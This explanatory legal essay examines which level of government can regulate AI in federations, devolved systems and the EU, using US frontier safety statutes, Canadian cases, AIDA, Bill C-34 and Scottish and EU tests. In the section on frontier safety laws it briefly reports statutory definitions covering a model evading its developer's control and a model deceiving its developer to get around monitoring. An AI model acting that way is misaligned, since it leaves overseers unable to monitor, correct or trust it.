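# Which level of government has jurisdiction over AI

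## How countries divide lawmaking power, and where AI falls

Jurisdiction over artificial intelligence (AI) is the legal authority to make rules for the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them. In a country with a single legislature, such as New Zealand, that legislature can make law on AI as it can on any other subject. In many other places, two or more legislatures make law for the same people. A company in Toronto must follow both Canadian federal law and Ontario law, and one in Munich must follow the laws of Bavaria, the German federation and the European Union. A constitution, or in the Union's case a pair of treaties, divides lawmaking power among the legislatures by subject.

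Here, "state" means any subnational unit with its own legislature, such as an American state, a Canadian province, a German Land, a Spanish autonomous community, or Scotland. "Member states" are the countries in the European Union. The "national level" is the federal or central government or, for the Union, its institutions.

Countries have come to divide lawmaking power in two ways. Some are unions of governments that already existed. The thirteen American states and, a little over a century later, the six Australian colonies agreed to a common legislature for matters such as defence and customs, and kept the rest of their powers. The Canadian colonies united in 1867 on terms that let French-speaking Quebec keep its own civil law. Other countries began with a strong central government, which later gave some of its powers to regional ones, as Spain did under its 1978 constitution and the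 United Kingdom did for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in 1998. Both arrangements let people who differ in language, law or politics govern themselves on some matters and act together on others.

### Lists and remainders

A head of power is a subject that a constitution lists for one level of government, such as trade and commerce, bankruptcy or hospitals. No list is complete, so every system also needs a rule for subjects the drafters left out. Authority over those subjects is called the residual power. The level that holds it can legislate on something new without pointing to any entry on a list, while the other level has to find an entry that fits.

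The United States Constitution has a single list of subjects on which Congress may legislate. Article I, section 8 includes commerce between the states, patents and the armed forces. The Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people, so the states hold the residual power. Australia followed this design in 1901. Section 51 of its constitution lists about forty subjects, including trade among the states and "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", and the states may also legislate on most of them. Mexico uses the same design with a much longer list. Article 73 gives the federal Congress power over commerce in general, while the American text covers only commerce that crosses a border. Article 124 leaves to the states any power the constitution does not expressly grant to federal officials. The German Länder also hold the residual power, although the federal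 lists cover most of economic life.

Section 91 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 assigns subjects such as banking, criminal law and the regulation of trade and commerce to the federal Parliament. Section 92 assigns others to the provinces, including hospitals and "property and civil rights in the province". Parliament can also make laws for the peace, order and good government of Canada on matters outside the provincial list. This power is narrower than the text suggests, because judges have interpreted "property and civil rights" to include contracts, most employment and much of the regulation of business.

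India's 1950 constitution sorts subjects of legislation into three lists. Parliament makes laws on subjects in the Union List, which includes defence, banking and telecommunications. State legislatures make laws on those in the State List, which includes police and public health. Both can make laws on those in the Concurrent List, which includes criminal law, contracts and labour welfare. Article 248 gives Parliament power over any subject not on the lists.

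The Scotland Act 1998 lists the matters reserved to the United Kingdom Parliament at Westminster, such as defence, employment law and data protection. The Scottish Parliament may legislate on the rest, subject to a few general limits, so in practice Scotland holds the residual power. But the Act also preserves Westminster's power to make any law for Scotland, reserved or not, so the division rests on an ordinary statute and political convention. In Spain, the autonomous communities may use their founding statutes to claim subjects that are not on the central government's list, and the central government keeps whatever they don't claim.

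The European Union has only the powers that its member states conferred on it by treaty, and the member states keep the rest. Its authority varies by subject. The Union alone sets customs duties and competition rules for the internal market. It shares power over consumer protection and energy with the member states, and on health care and education it mostly supports what they do.

Residual power covers only matters that fit no listed head of power, and a law about AI usually fits several. So even if AI is missing from the lists, it does not automatically fall to whoever holds the residual power. If it did, AI would belong to the states in the United States and Australia, the Scottish Parliament in Scotland, the member states in the European Union, and the national level in Canada and India.

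### Electricity, then AI

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy ends up using it, as with steam power, electricity and the computer. Constitutions sort laws by subject, which suits such a technology poorly because it turns up in nearly every subject.

The US Constitution does not mention electricity, and in the early twentieth century state commissions set the prices that power companies charged. Then companies began to sell across state lines. Rhode Island's commission raised the price of electricity that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts, and in 1927 the Supreme Court ruled in *Public Utilities Commission v. Attleboro* that the state could not regulate such a sale. Congress filled the gap in 1935. Since then, a federal commission has regulated wholesale sales and transmission between states, while the states have kept control of retail prices,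 local distribution and most decisions about power stations. These rules cover only the supply of electricity. Building codes govern the wiring in a house, and workplace law governs unguarded machines that run on electricity.

Some constitutions name electricity, but they assign it to different levels of government. Mexico puts it on the federal list. India puts it on the Concurrent List, with taxes on its sale on the State List. A 1982 amendment gave the Canadian provinces power over the sites and facilities that generate it, whereas the Scotland Act reserves generation, transmission, distribution and supply to Westminster. These provisions cover the electricity industry and don't change who regulates the uses of electricity. In Scotland, for example, electricity supply is reserved, but the health service that uses it in operating theatres is devolved. Similarly, an amendment that added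 "artificial intelligence" to such a list would probably settle who regulates the companies that train and sell models, but much less about who regulates the hospitals, employers and police forces that use them.

When a company in San Francisco trains a model and sells access to it over the internet, the sale is trade, and trade across borders is a national matter almost everywhere. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise patient records, that use falls under health care, which belongs mainly to the provinces in Canada, the states in India and the devolved government in Scotland. An employer who uses it to screen job applications comes under employment law, which is provincial for most Canadian workplaces, reserved to Westminster in Scotland and open to both levels of government in India. Someone who uses it to write fraudulent letters commits a crime, normally under the federal code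 in Canada and under state law in Australia. The text it produces may count as speech, which the US Constitution protects against both Congress and the states. An army that uses it to plan operations is engaged in defence, which is a national power in every federation and which EU member states have largely kept for themselves.

The European Union's treaties contain no article on AI. When the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, its legislators relied on their power over the internal market. For a few rules on biometric identification, they also relied on the treaty article on data protection.

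### Three questions about any AI law

No level of government has jurisdiction over AI as a whole, so lawyers and courts have to consider each statute separately. Nearly every dispute over a statute depends on three questions.

To decide whether a legislature had the power to pass a law, courts determine what the law is mainly about and match it to a head of power, a step lawyers call characterisation. A law from either level of government can fail this test if its subject belongs to the other level. American states seldom have trouble because they hold the residual power, whereas a Canadian province has to bring its law under an entry in section 92.

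A state law and a national law can both be valid and still conflict. In most federations, the national law then prevails. Americans call this preemption, Canadians call it paramountcy, and Australians call it inconsistency.

A state's AI law may reach too far beyond its borders. A model trained in one place can be sold everywhere soon after, so one state's rule for developers may in practice become a rule for customers in all the other states, who had no vote on it.

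A law has to pass all three tests, and the result of each can change at a different time. A state law may be within the state's power when enacted and burden nobody outside the state, but lose its force years later because the national legislature passes a statute on the same subject.

### The three American frontier safety laws

Three American states have so far enacted frontier safety laws, which place transparency, testing or incident-reporting duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California was the first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He argued in his signing statement that California should shape AI policy beyond its own borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum,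 a data policy think tank. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first of the three to require independent audits. Before signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

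SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their wording. In all three, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A hospital or software firm that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about the New York act.

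The three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

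The heaviest duty applies only to large developers, each of which must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, responds when it finds them, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The statutes let the company choose its safety measures but penalize it for breaking its own published rules.

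Lighter duties extend to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. On releasing a new model it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
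- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed, so reports will probably be rare, and a near miss may never lead to one. Oddly, all frontier developers have a duty to report, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

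The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, supervisors and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
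| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership and contact filing by large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
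| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) because the statute does not specify one; the other dates are in the acts. By these dates, only SB 53 is in force in early December 2026. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's act does not.

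AI fits badly into the usual subjects of legislation, and the row on who receives the reports is a small example. Three legislatures passed nearly the same law, but two chose emergency agencies to receive the reports and the third chose a financial regulator. SB 53 alone adds provisions to three codes: safety duties to the business and professions code, whistleblower protections to the labour code, and a plan for a public computing cluster to the government code.

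All three statutes also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will designate only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, and compliance with that rule then counts as compliance with the whole act. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

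California and Illinois both restrict local regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois declares the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. Congress has not enacted a frontier safety law, but bills drafted there in 2026 would place similar limits on the states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

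New York's act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and its definition of a frontier developer does not mention the state. A court would have to decide how far SB 53 extends.

### The sample law

A shortened SB 53 makes a convenient specimen to put before the courts of each system. Call it the sample law, and suppose that an American state, a Canadian province, a German Land or any other state has enacted it in these terms:

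> A large developer is a company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework on its website that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models, and it must comply with that framework. It must report any serious incident involving its models to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The state's attorney general, or the equivalent officer, may sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

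"Catastrophic risk" has the same meaning as in SB 53, and "serious incident" covers the four kinds of event that SB 53 calls critical safety incidents. The sample law leaves out smaller developers, release reports, the 24-hour rule, whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. It also leaves out both of SB 53's concessions to federal law, so if a national statute on the same subject is passed, the constitution determines which law prevails. Like SB 53, it does not specify where the developer must be based, where it must have trained the model, or where its customers must live.

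## Deciding what a law is mainly about

Few laws have only one subject. The sample law concerns company disclosures, public safety and dangerous weapons, and a constitution may give each of those subjects to a different legislature. A court has to choose one description of the law, and that choice often decides the case.

### Pith and substance

Canadian judges have called a law's main subject its "pith and substance" since the 1890s, and Indian courts also use the phrase. Canadian judges use "characterisation" only for identifying that subject, and "classification" for matching it to a head of power.

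To characterise a law, judges look at its purpose and its effects. They look for the purpose in the law's title, wording and structure, and in parliamentary debates and government papers from the time, because a legislature can give a law a misleading title. The legal effects are the rights and duties that the text creates, and the practical effects are what happens when people apply it. The judge then sums up the findings in a phrase. *"Pith and Substance" Re-examined* (Lee, 2025) sets out the Supreme Court of Canada's rules for this phrase. It must be as precise as possible, because a vague subject such as "the economy" would fit heads of power on both the federal and provincial lists. It must also avoid the wording of the heads of power, since a judge who describes a law as "criminal law" has already classified it.

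A law's main subject alone determines which level of government can pass it. A federal bankruptcy law can change what happens to contracts that provincial law governs, and a provincial road safety law can slow down trucks from other provinces. Courts call these effects incidental, and both laws remain valid.

Lee compares deciding whether a law falls under a head of power to deciding whether an object breaks a park's ban on "vehicles". The answer depends on the object and on how broadly one reads "vehicle". Similarly, he argues, judges who seem to disagree about what a law does may really disagree about how far a head of power extends. He uses two Supreme Court cases on genetics and fertility as examples.

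### The same law, read three ways

Both cases were references, in which a government asks a court to rule on a law without waiting for someone to sue. Both concerned the federal power over criminal law. A Canadian law counts as criminal law if it contains a prohibition, backs it with a penalty and has a criminal law purpose, such as protecting health, safety or morality. Most regulatory statutes contain prohibitions and penalties, so the dispute is usually about purpose.

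The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) concerned a 2004 federal statute that banned human cloning and payments to surrogate mothers. The statute also required clinics and researchers to hold a federal licence for "controlled activities", such as handling human embryos. Quebec accepted the outright bans as criminal law and challenged most of the rest.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020) concerned a 2017 statute that forbids requiring a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract or service, and forbids using a person's results without written consent. Quebec again challenged the law, and this time the federal attorney general agreed that Parliament had exceeded its powers. The Canadian Coalition for Genetic Fairness, an advocacy group, appealed, and the Court upheld the statute.

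| Year | Judges | What they took the law to be about | Whose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | McLachlin and three others | Banning practices that offend moral values or endanger health and security | Federal |
| 2010 | LeBel, Deschamps and two others | Regulating fertility treatment as a health service | Provincial |
| 2010 | Cromwell | Regulating nearly all research and clinical practice in assisted reproduction | Provincial, apart from a few sections |
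| 2020 | Karakatsanis and two others | Giving people control over what genetic tests reveal, so as to prevent discrimination | Federal |
| 2020 | Moldaver and Côté | Protecting the health of people who avoid testing out of fear | Federal |
| 2020 | Kasirer and three others | Regulating contracts, goods and services, above all insurance and employment | Provincial |

In 2010 the judges disagreed about how much of the statute to look at. Chief Justice McLachlin started from the whole Act, which she saw as a series of bans and the rules for administering them, so she treated the licences as a detail. Justices LeBel and Deschamps started from the sections that Quebec had challenged. They found nothing reprehensible in the controlled activities, which helped people to have children, and noted that Quebec law already covered consent and licensing for fertility clinics. They added that Parliament's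 wish for uniform national standards was not a criminal law purpose. The other judges split four to four, so Justice Cromwell's vote decided every challenged section. The rules on donors' consent, donors' age and the repayment of surrogates' expenses survived, and the general licensing requirement was struck down.

In 2020 the judges agreed on what the statute prohibited but disagreed on what it was mainly about. The majority focused on its aim, which was to stop people from fearing that their genes would be used against them, while the four dissenters focused on its method, which was to change the terms on which companies make contracts. Contracts are a provincial subject, so on the dissenters' description Parliament had no authority to pass the law. The law firm Torys (2020) concluded that the split depended entirely on these characterisations. *Erring in Law and in Fact* (Joly, Dalpé and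 colleagues) argues that the majority misidentified the law's main subject, or "pith and substance", and that evidence of genetic discrimination was limited.

Their complaint about evidence matters for AI because lawmakers mostly want to prevent AI disasters that have not yet occurred. Justice Karakatsanis required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm" to a public interest, with no proof of how serious the harm would be. The dissenters wanted Parliament to define the threat well and offer evidence for it. Justice Moldaver thought there was ample evidence that people were refusing tests and dying of preventable illness, so he did not need to decide the minimum required. Five judges agreed on the result, but no majority agreed on how much proof is required.

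### Subjects that are too broad to assign

The two lists in Canada's constitution were drafted in the 1860s, and AI is one of many modern concerns missing from them. *When should health be treated as a subject of criminal law?* (2013) describes how both levels of government make laws on health, since neither has jurisdiction over all of it. The closest precedent for AI is probably the environment, which the Library of Parliament's *Federal and Provincial Jurisdiction to Regulate Environmental Issues* (2013) notes is on neither list.

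In *Friends of the Oldman River Society v. Canada (Minister of Transport)* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a dam that Alberta was building. The federal transport minister had approved the dam, which needed federal approval because the river was navigable. An environmental group sued to force a federal environmental assessment and won. Justice La Forest called the environment "a constitutionally abstruse matter" that overlaps with many federal and provincial powers, and he did not assign it to either level of government. Parliament could require an assessment because the dam affected navigation, fisheries and Indigenous lands, which are federal subjects.

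Parliament later tried to go further with the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, which let the federal government review large projects, such as mines and highways, and stop those whose harmful effects it judged to be against the public interest. In *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), five of seven judges found the main part of the scheme invalid. According to JD Supra, they found that the scheme was not really directed at "effects within federal jurisdiction" and that the Act defined those effects more widely than federal power allows. The two dissenters read the same provisions as a way of managing specific kinds of harm. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to narrow it.

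According to ABlawg (2023), a University of Calgary law blog, the ruling allows federal laws on activities that are mainly provincial, but Parliament should tailor such laws to the aspects that fall under its own powers. A mine must follow federal fisheries law, for example, but Parliament's power over fisheries does not give it control of the mine. Both levels of government "can exercise leadership in environmental protection", according to the Court's summary.

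If courts treat AI in the same way, a federal statute about "AI" would need to rest on another subject, such as banking for systems that approve loans. The comparison works less well for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and a legislature can define them by computing power. Under a separate doctrine, national concern, courts consider whether a subject is distinct enough for Parliament to take it over.

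### Other courts' tests

Australia's High Court stopped using the phrase "pith and substance" in the mid-twentieth century. A federal law there is valid if it has a real connection with any subject on the federal list, even if it also deals with subjects not on the list, so judges need not identify one main subject.

Under the Scotland Act 1998, a law is outside the Scottish Parliament's powers if it "relates to" a matter reserved to Westminster. To decide this, judges must consider the purpose of each provision, having regard to its effect. The UK Supreme Court has said that the connection to the reserved matter must be more than loose or consequential.

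In *Imperial Tobacco v Lord Advocate* (2012), a cigarette company challenged a Scottish statute that banned cigarette vending machines and tobacco displays in shops. It argued that both bans regulated the sale of goods to consumers, which is a reserved matter. The Court unanimously upheld the statute. Although the bans restricted how shops could sell a product, their purpose was to make cigarettes less visible and harder to get so that fewer people would smoke, and public health is devolved. The judges reasoned that the reserved matter was about protecting consumers from unfair trading. Lord Hope, who gave the judgment, told judges to take their guidance from the Scotland Act and not from federations elsewhere.

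The Scottish test is more generous than the Canadian one in one respect, because Scotland in practice holds the residual power. It can also be stricter, because a provision with two purposes fails if one relates to a reserved matter, unless that purpose is of no real significance.

European Union judges use objective evidence of a law's aim and content to decide whether its legal basis, the treaty article that the legislators cited, can support it. The most important article for technology is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to create a single market.

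A tobacco case also set the limits of that power. In 1998 the Union banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany argued that the ban was really a health law, and the treaty rules out harmonisation of national health laws. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court of Justice annulled the directive. The judges accepted that health could be a decisive reason for a market law, but held that the law must genuinely improve the market by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. The Union could ban advertising in newspapers, because newspapers cross borders and different national rules might stop them. But banning advertising on parasols and ashtrays in cafés did not make trade easier. The Union passed a narrower directive in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

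### The legal basis of the EU AI Act

The Union has no general power over safety or ethics, so it wrote the AI Act of 2024 largely as a law about products. Its preamble presents AI systems as goods and services that circulate easily between countries. Some member states had already considered their own AI rules, and the preamble says that differing rules would break up the market. *Tobacco Advertising* requires this argument. The argument also helps explain why most of the Act's duties apply when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service.

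Article 114 offers weak support for rules about police scanning faces in a railway station, because the police aren't selling anything. The legislators therefore added Article 16, the data protection article, for limits on uses such as real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Rules based on Article 114 bind every member state, but Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of the Union's police cooperation, so they do not have to follow all of the rules based on Article 16.

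### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's federal government tried to solve the same problem with two heads of power. In June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, a package of privacy reforms that included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have required companies to assess "high-impact" AI systems, reduce the risk of harm and biased output, keep records, and notify a minister if a system was likely to cause material harm. Its drafters left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

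The Act's two purposes under clause 4 were to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems" through common requirements across Canada and to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. This wording closely matches the federal powers over trade and criminal law, which suggests it was written partly for judges who might later review the Act.

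Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, found that AIDA relied mainly on trade, even for its criminal law purpose. Most of its offences punished companies for neglecting duties that came with a "regulated activity", which the bill defined as something done in the course of interprovincial or international trade. She also noticed a problem with timing. Canada's privacy law applies when a person hands over data in a commercial exchange, but AIDA applied while engineers were still designing a system, when there might not yet be a sale. She thought its reach would in practice depend on whether the developer was a business with customers in another province or country.

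Others doubted that a reference to trade would be enough. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, told the parliamentary committee that Parliament had "very little jurisdiction" over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto or a small company in Nova Scotia that decides to use an AI system (openparliament.ca). The law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) cited the 2023 ruling on impact assessment as a warning and argued that writing "trade and commerce" into a bill does not make it a trade law.

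The criminal law basis had a different weakness. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute told *Canadian Lawyer* that it left the bill in a "precarious situation" because so much depended on regulations and official discretion. They expected any challenge to start there. They would have preferred to base the bill on national concern or the general branch of the trade power, which covers trade across the country as a whole.

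The Supreme Court's 2010 decision on the Assisted Human Reproduction Act suggests that concerns about the validity of the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) were justified. AIDA's "common requirements" resemble the national standards that Justices LeBel and Deschamps refused to treat as criminal law, and its coverage of design, development and use resembles the broad regulation that Justice Cromwell objected to. AI systems, like fertility treatments, are mostly useful, which makes it harder to justify regulating them under the criminal law power. A court could have upheld a ban on reckless deployment and still struck down the record-keeping requirements.

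Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar and former Quebec minister of intergovernmental affairs who was used to arguing the provinces' side, defended the bill in *Policy Options* (2023). He saw AI as a collection of federal and provincial matters, with each level free to regulate its own part. He considered AIDA valid because it kept to trade and serious harm, and he even called it timid because it left the provinces so much room. His defence is convincing for companies that sell AI systems across borders, but it does little to justify federal regulation of the university laboratory. It also assumes that the regulations would have stayed as narrow as clause 4.

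No court ever ruled on AIDA. It died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all pending bills.

### Bill C-34

The government's next attempt covered much less. Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), was introduced on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and place duties on the operators of social media platforms, other online services and AI chatbots. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes that the bill addresses seven categories of harmful content taken from an earlier bill. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate such content and have protocols for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The bill would also bar children under 16 from social media accounts unless the Commission has approved the platform's safety plan.

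Compared with AIDA, the bill leaves out most of the economy. It sets no rules for hiring software, medical AI or the training of models. Like AIDA, though, it leaves much to future regulations. These will largely determine the bill's scope, as BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* explains, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, counts dozens of key issues left to them.

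The constitutional basis of Bill C-34 is open to argument. In a dispute over how the bill defines hate speech, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) gives the government's obvious reply, that C-34 "is not criminal legislation". That may be a good answer in a debate about free speech, but the division of powers does not depend on the label or on whether anyone can go to prison. DLA Piper (2026) lists criminal fines of up to $20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue for the most serious offences, so a court could well see a prohibition and a penalty, as in a criminal law. The government could also rely on the federal power over communications networks that cross provincial borders, although it is unclear whether a chatbot company runs one.

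On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority. One witness, a doctor at a Toronto children's hospital, asked for better education about the online world and more mental health care. MediaPolicy.ca expects this request to fail, partly because the provinces control education and mental health care.

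### Classifying the sample law

Suppose a Canadian province passes the sample law. The province would describe it as business regulation, which falls under "property and civil rights in the province". Section 92 also lets provinces enforce their laws with penalties. A developer could reply that the law is really about preventing mass death and the spread of chemical and nuclear weapons, which sounds like criminal law.

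Nova Scotia lost a case of that kind in *R v Morgentaler* (1993). It had banned abortions outside hospitals and presented the ban as health policy, but the Supreme Court read the legislature's debates and concluded that the province wanted to suppress abortion clinics as a public wrong. The sample law doesn't forbid any model and lets each company choose its own precautions, so a province defending it would have the better argument. Speeches about weapons of mass destruction in the legislature would weaken that argument. Whether the law can bind a developer in San Francisco is a separate question.

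If Parliament passed the same text as criminal law, it could point to a threat carefully defined down to the number of deaths, which AIDA lacked. The law's form would be harder to defend because it looks more like regulation than criminal law. A company would break the law mainly by departing from rules it had written for itself, and the government would then sue for a civil penalty.

The sample law is more likely to fall outside the Scottish Parliament's powers than the tobacco display ban was. Its purpose is to protect the public from disasters. Public safety in general is not a reserved matter, but product safety, internet services, national security and the control of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are. The display ban did not change cigarettes themselves, whereas a safety framework is meant to change how a developer tests and protects its model. British lawyers disagree about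 whether software supplied over the internet counts as a product. Even if it does not, the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with weapons, and a court might treat that as a second, reserved purpose. The Scottish Parliament could reduce this risk by deleting the reference to weapons, but the law would then leave out one of the main dangers it is supposed to address.

The European Union's test applies to laws the Union itself makes, so the question is whether the Union could enact the sample law for all its member states. Most of it would fit under Article 114. If member states wrote their own rules for frontier developers, companies that sell across the Union would face obstacles, and the Court has accepted that the Union may act before such obstacles appear if they are likely. The AI Act already places similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

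The sample law's definition of a large developer is the doubtful part, because it covers any company that has trained a big enough model, even if the company never sells it. A model that stays inside the laboratory crosses no border, much like the ashtrays in the café. The Union could answer that strict rules in one country and lax ones in another would distort competition between laboratories. It would have to show that the distortion was appreciable, and a developer that had kept its model in-house would have good reason to contest that.

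## Laws that belong to two governments at once

Pith and substance assigns a law to one level of government, but both levels can sometimes regulate the same activity. In Ontario, a person who drives drunk commits a federal crime and can also lose a provincial driving licence. Parliament punishes dangerous conduct under its criminal law power, and the province decides who may drive on its roads.

Most systems allow this kind of overlap because subjects such as health, trade and crime are hard to separate. If judges gave every activity to a single legislature, they would have to strike down a sensible law whenever two subjects overlapped, and a province could not take away the licence of a driver whom only Parliament could punish. India's Concurrent List, Article 74 of the German constitution and most of section 51 of the Australian constitution set out subjects on which both levels may legislate.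 The main Canadian lists are exclusive, so judges there had to find ways to allow overlap themselves.

### Canada's double aspect doctrine

Under the doctrine of double aspect, both levels may regulate the same activity, each for its own purpose. The doctrine began with the case of Archibald Hodge, a Toronto tavern keeper whom Ontario officials fined for allowing billiards when his licence forbade it. He argued that only Parliament could regulate the liquor trade, and the courts had upheld a federal temperance law in 1882. In 1883 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ruled against him, reasoning that a subject could fall within the provincial list "in one aspect and for one purpose" and within the federal list in another.

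The leading modern case, *Multiple Access v McCutcheon* (1982), concerned insider trading, the buying or selling of shares using confidential information. Parliament and Ontario had passed nearly identical rules that made insiders liable to the company for such trades. Multiple Access was a federally incorporated company with shares on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Insiders facing a claim under the Ontario rules argued that those rules could not apply because the federal ones already covered a federal company.

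A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld both sets of rules. Parliament can create companies and decide how their officers must treat shareholders, so the federal version was company law. Ontario can regulate the sale of shares as a matter of property and civil rights, so its version was securities law. Justice Dickson wrote for the majority that a court should accept a double aspect when the federal and provincial features of a rule are roughly equal in importance. He also held that two laws do not conflict merely because they duplicate each other, so the Ontario claim went ahead.

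Double aspect lets a province regulate some subjects that also have a federal side, but a province cannot make a decision reserved to the federal government, even to protect health. In 2010 the city of Châteauguay, near Montreal, tried to stop the phone company Rogers from putting up an antenna by freezing construction on the chosen site. The city cited its residents' health and well-being, which are valid provincial purposes. The Supreme Court struck the measure down in 2016 because it found that the city was choosing the location of a radio antenna, which only the federal government may do.

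### Australia and Wales

Australian judges allow overlap by requiring only that a federal law have a real connection with a listed power. A law can therefore have two subjects at once, which lawyers call dual characterisation.

In *Murphyores v Commonwealth* (1976), the mining company Murphyores held Queensland leases to extract mineral sands on Fraser Island (K'gari). The federal Parliament has no listed power over mining or the environment, but federal regulations banned the export of these minerals without a minister's approval. The minister wanted to consider an inquiry into the environmental damage before deciding, and Murphyores argued that he could consider only trade. The High Court unanimously rejected this, holding that a ban on exports is a law about trade with other countries, whatever the government's reason for it. Queensland's leases stayed valid, but without export permits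 the mining soon ended.

The same reasoning gives the Australian Parliament broad power over AI. The list of federal powers includes "trading corporations", and most AI developers are trading corporations. In 2006 the High Court relied on that power to uphold a nationwide employment law, although the constitution gives Parliament only a narrow power over industrial disputes. Parliament still has to show that a law is connected to one of its powers. In 1951 the High Court struck down a law dissolving the Australian Communist Party, even though the law's preamble repeatedly linked the party to threats to the country's defence. The judges held that Parliament could not give itself a power by declaring that the facts called for it.

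Wales had a similar rule for a time. Its legislature could make law only on listed subjects, which included agriculture. In 2013 Westminster abolished the board that set minimum farm wages in England and Wales, and the Welsh government wanted to keep such a system (Sherlock 2014, *Supreme Court ruling on Welsh legislation*). The Welsh legislature passed a bill to do so. The Attorney General for England and Wales argued before the UK Supreme Court that the bill was really about employment, which was not a listed subject.

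The Court upheld the bill in 2014 because its purpose was to support the farming industry, which was enough to make it relate to agriculture. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the bill could also be classified as an employment law, but this did not matter because the devolution statute did not require a bill to have only one classification.

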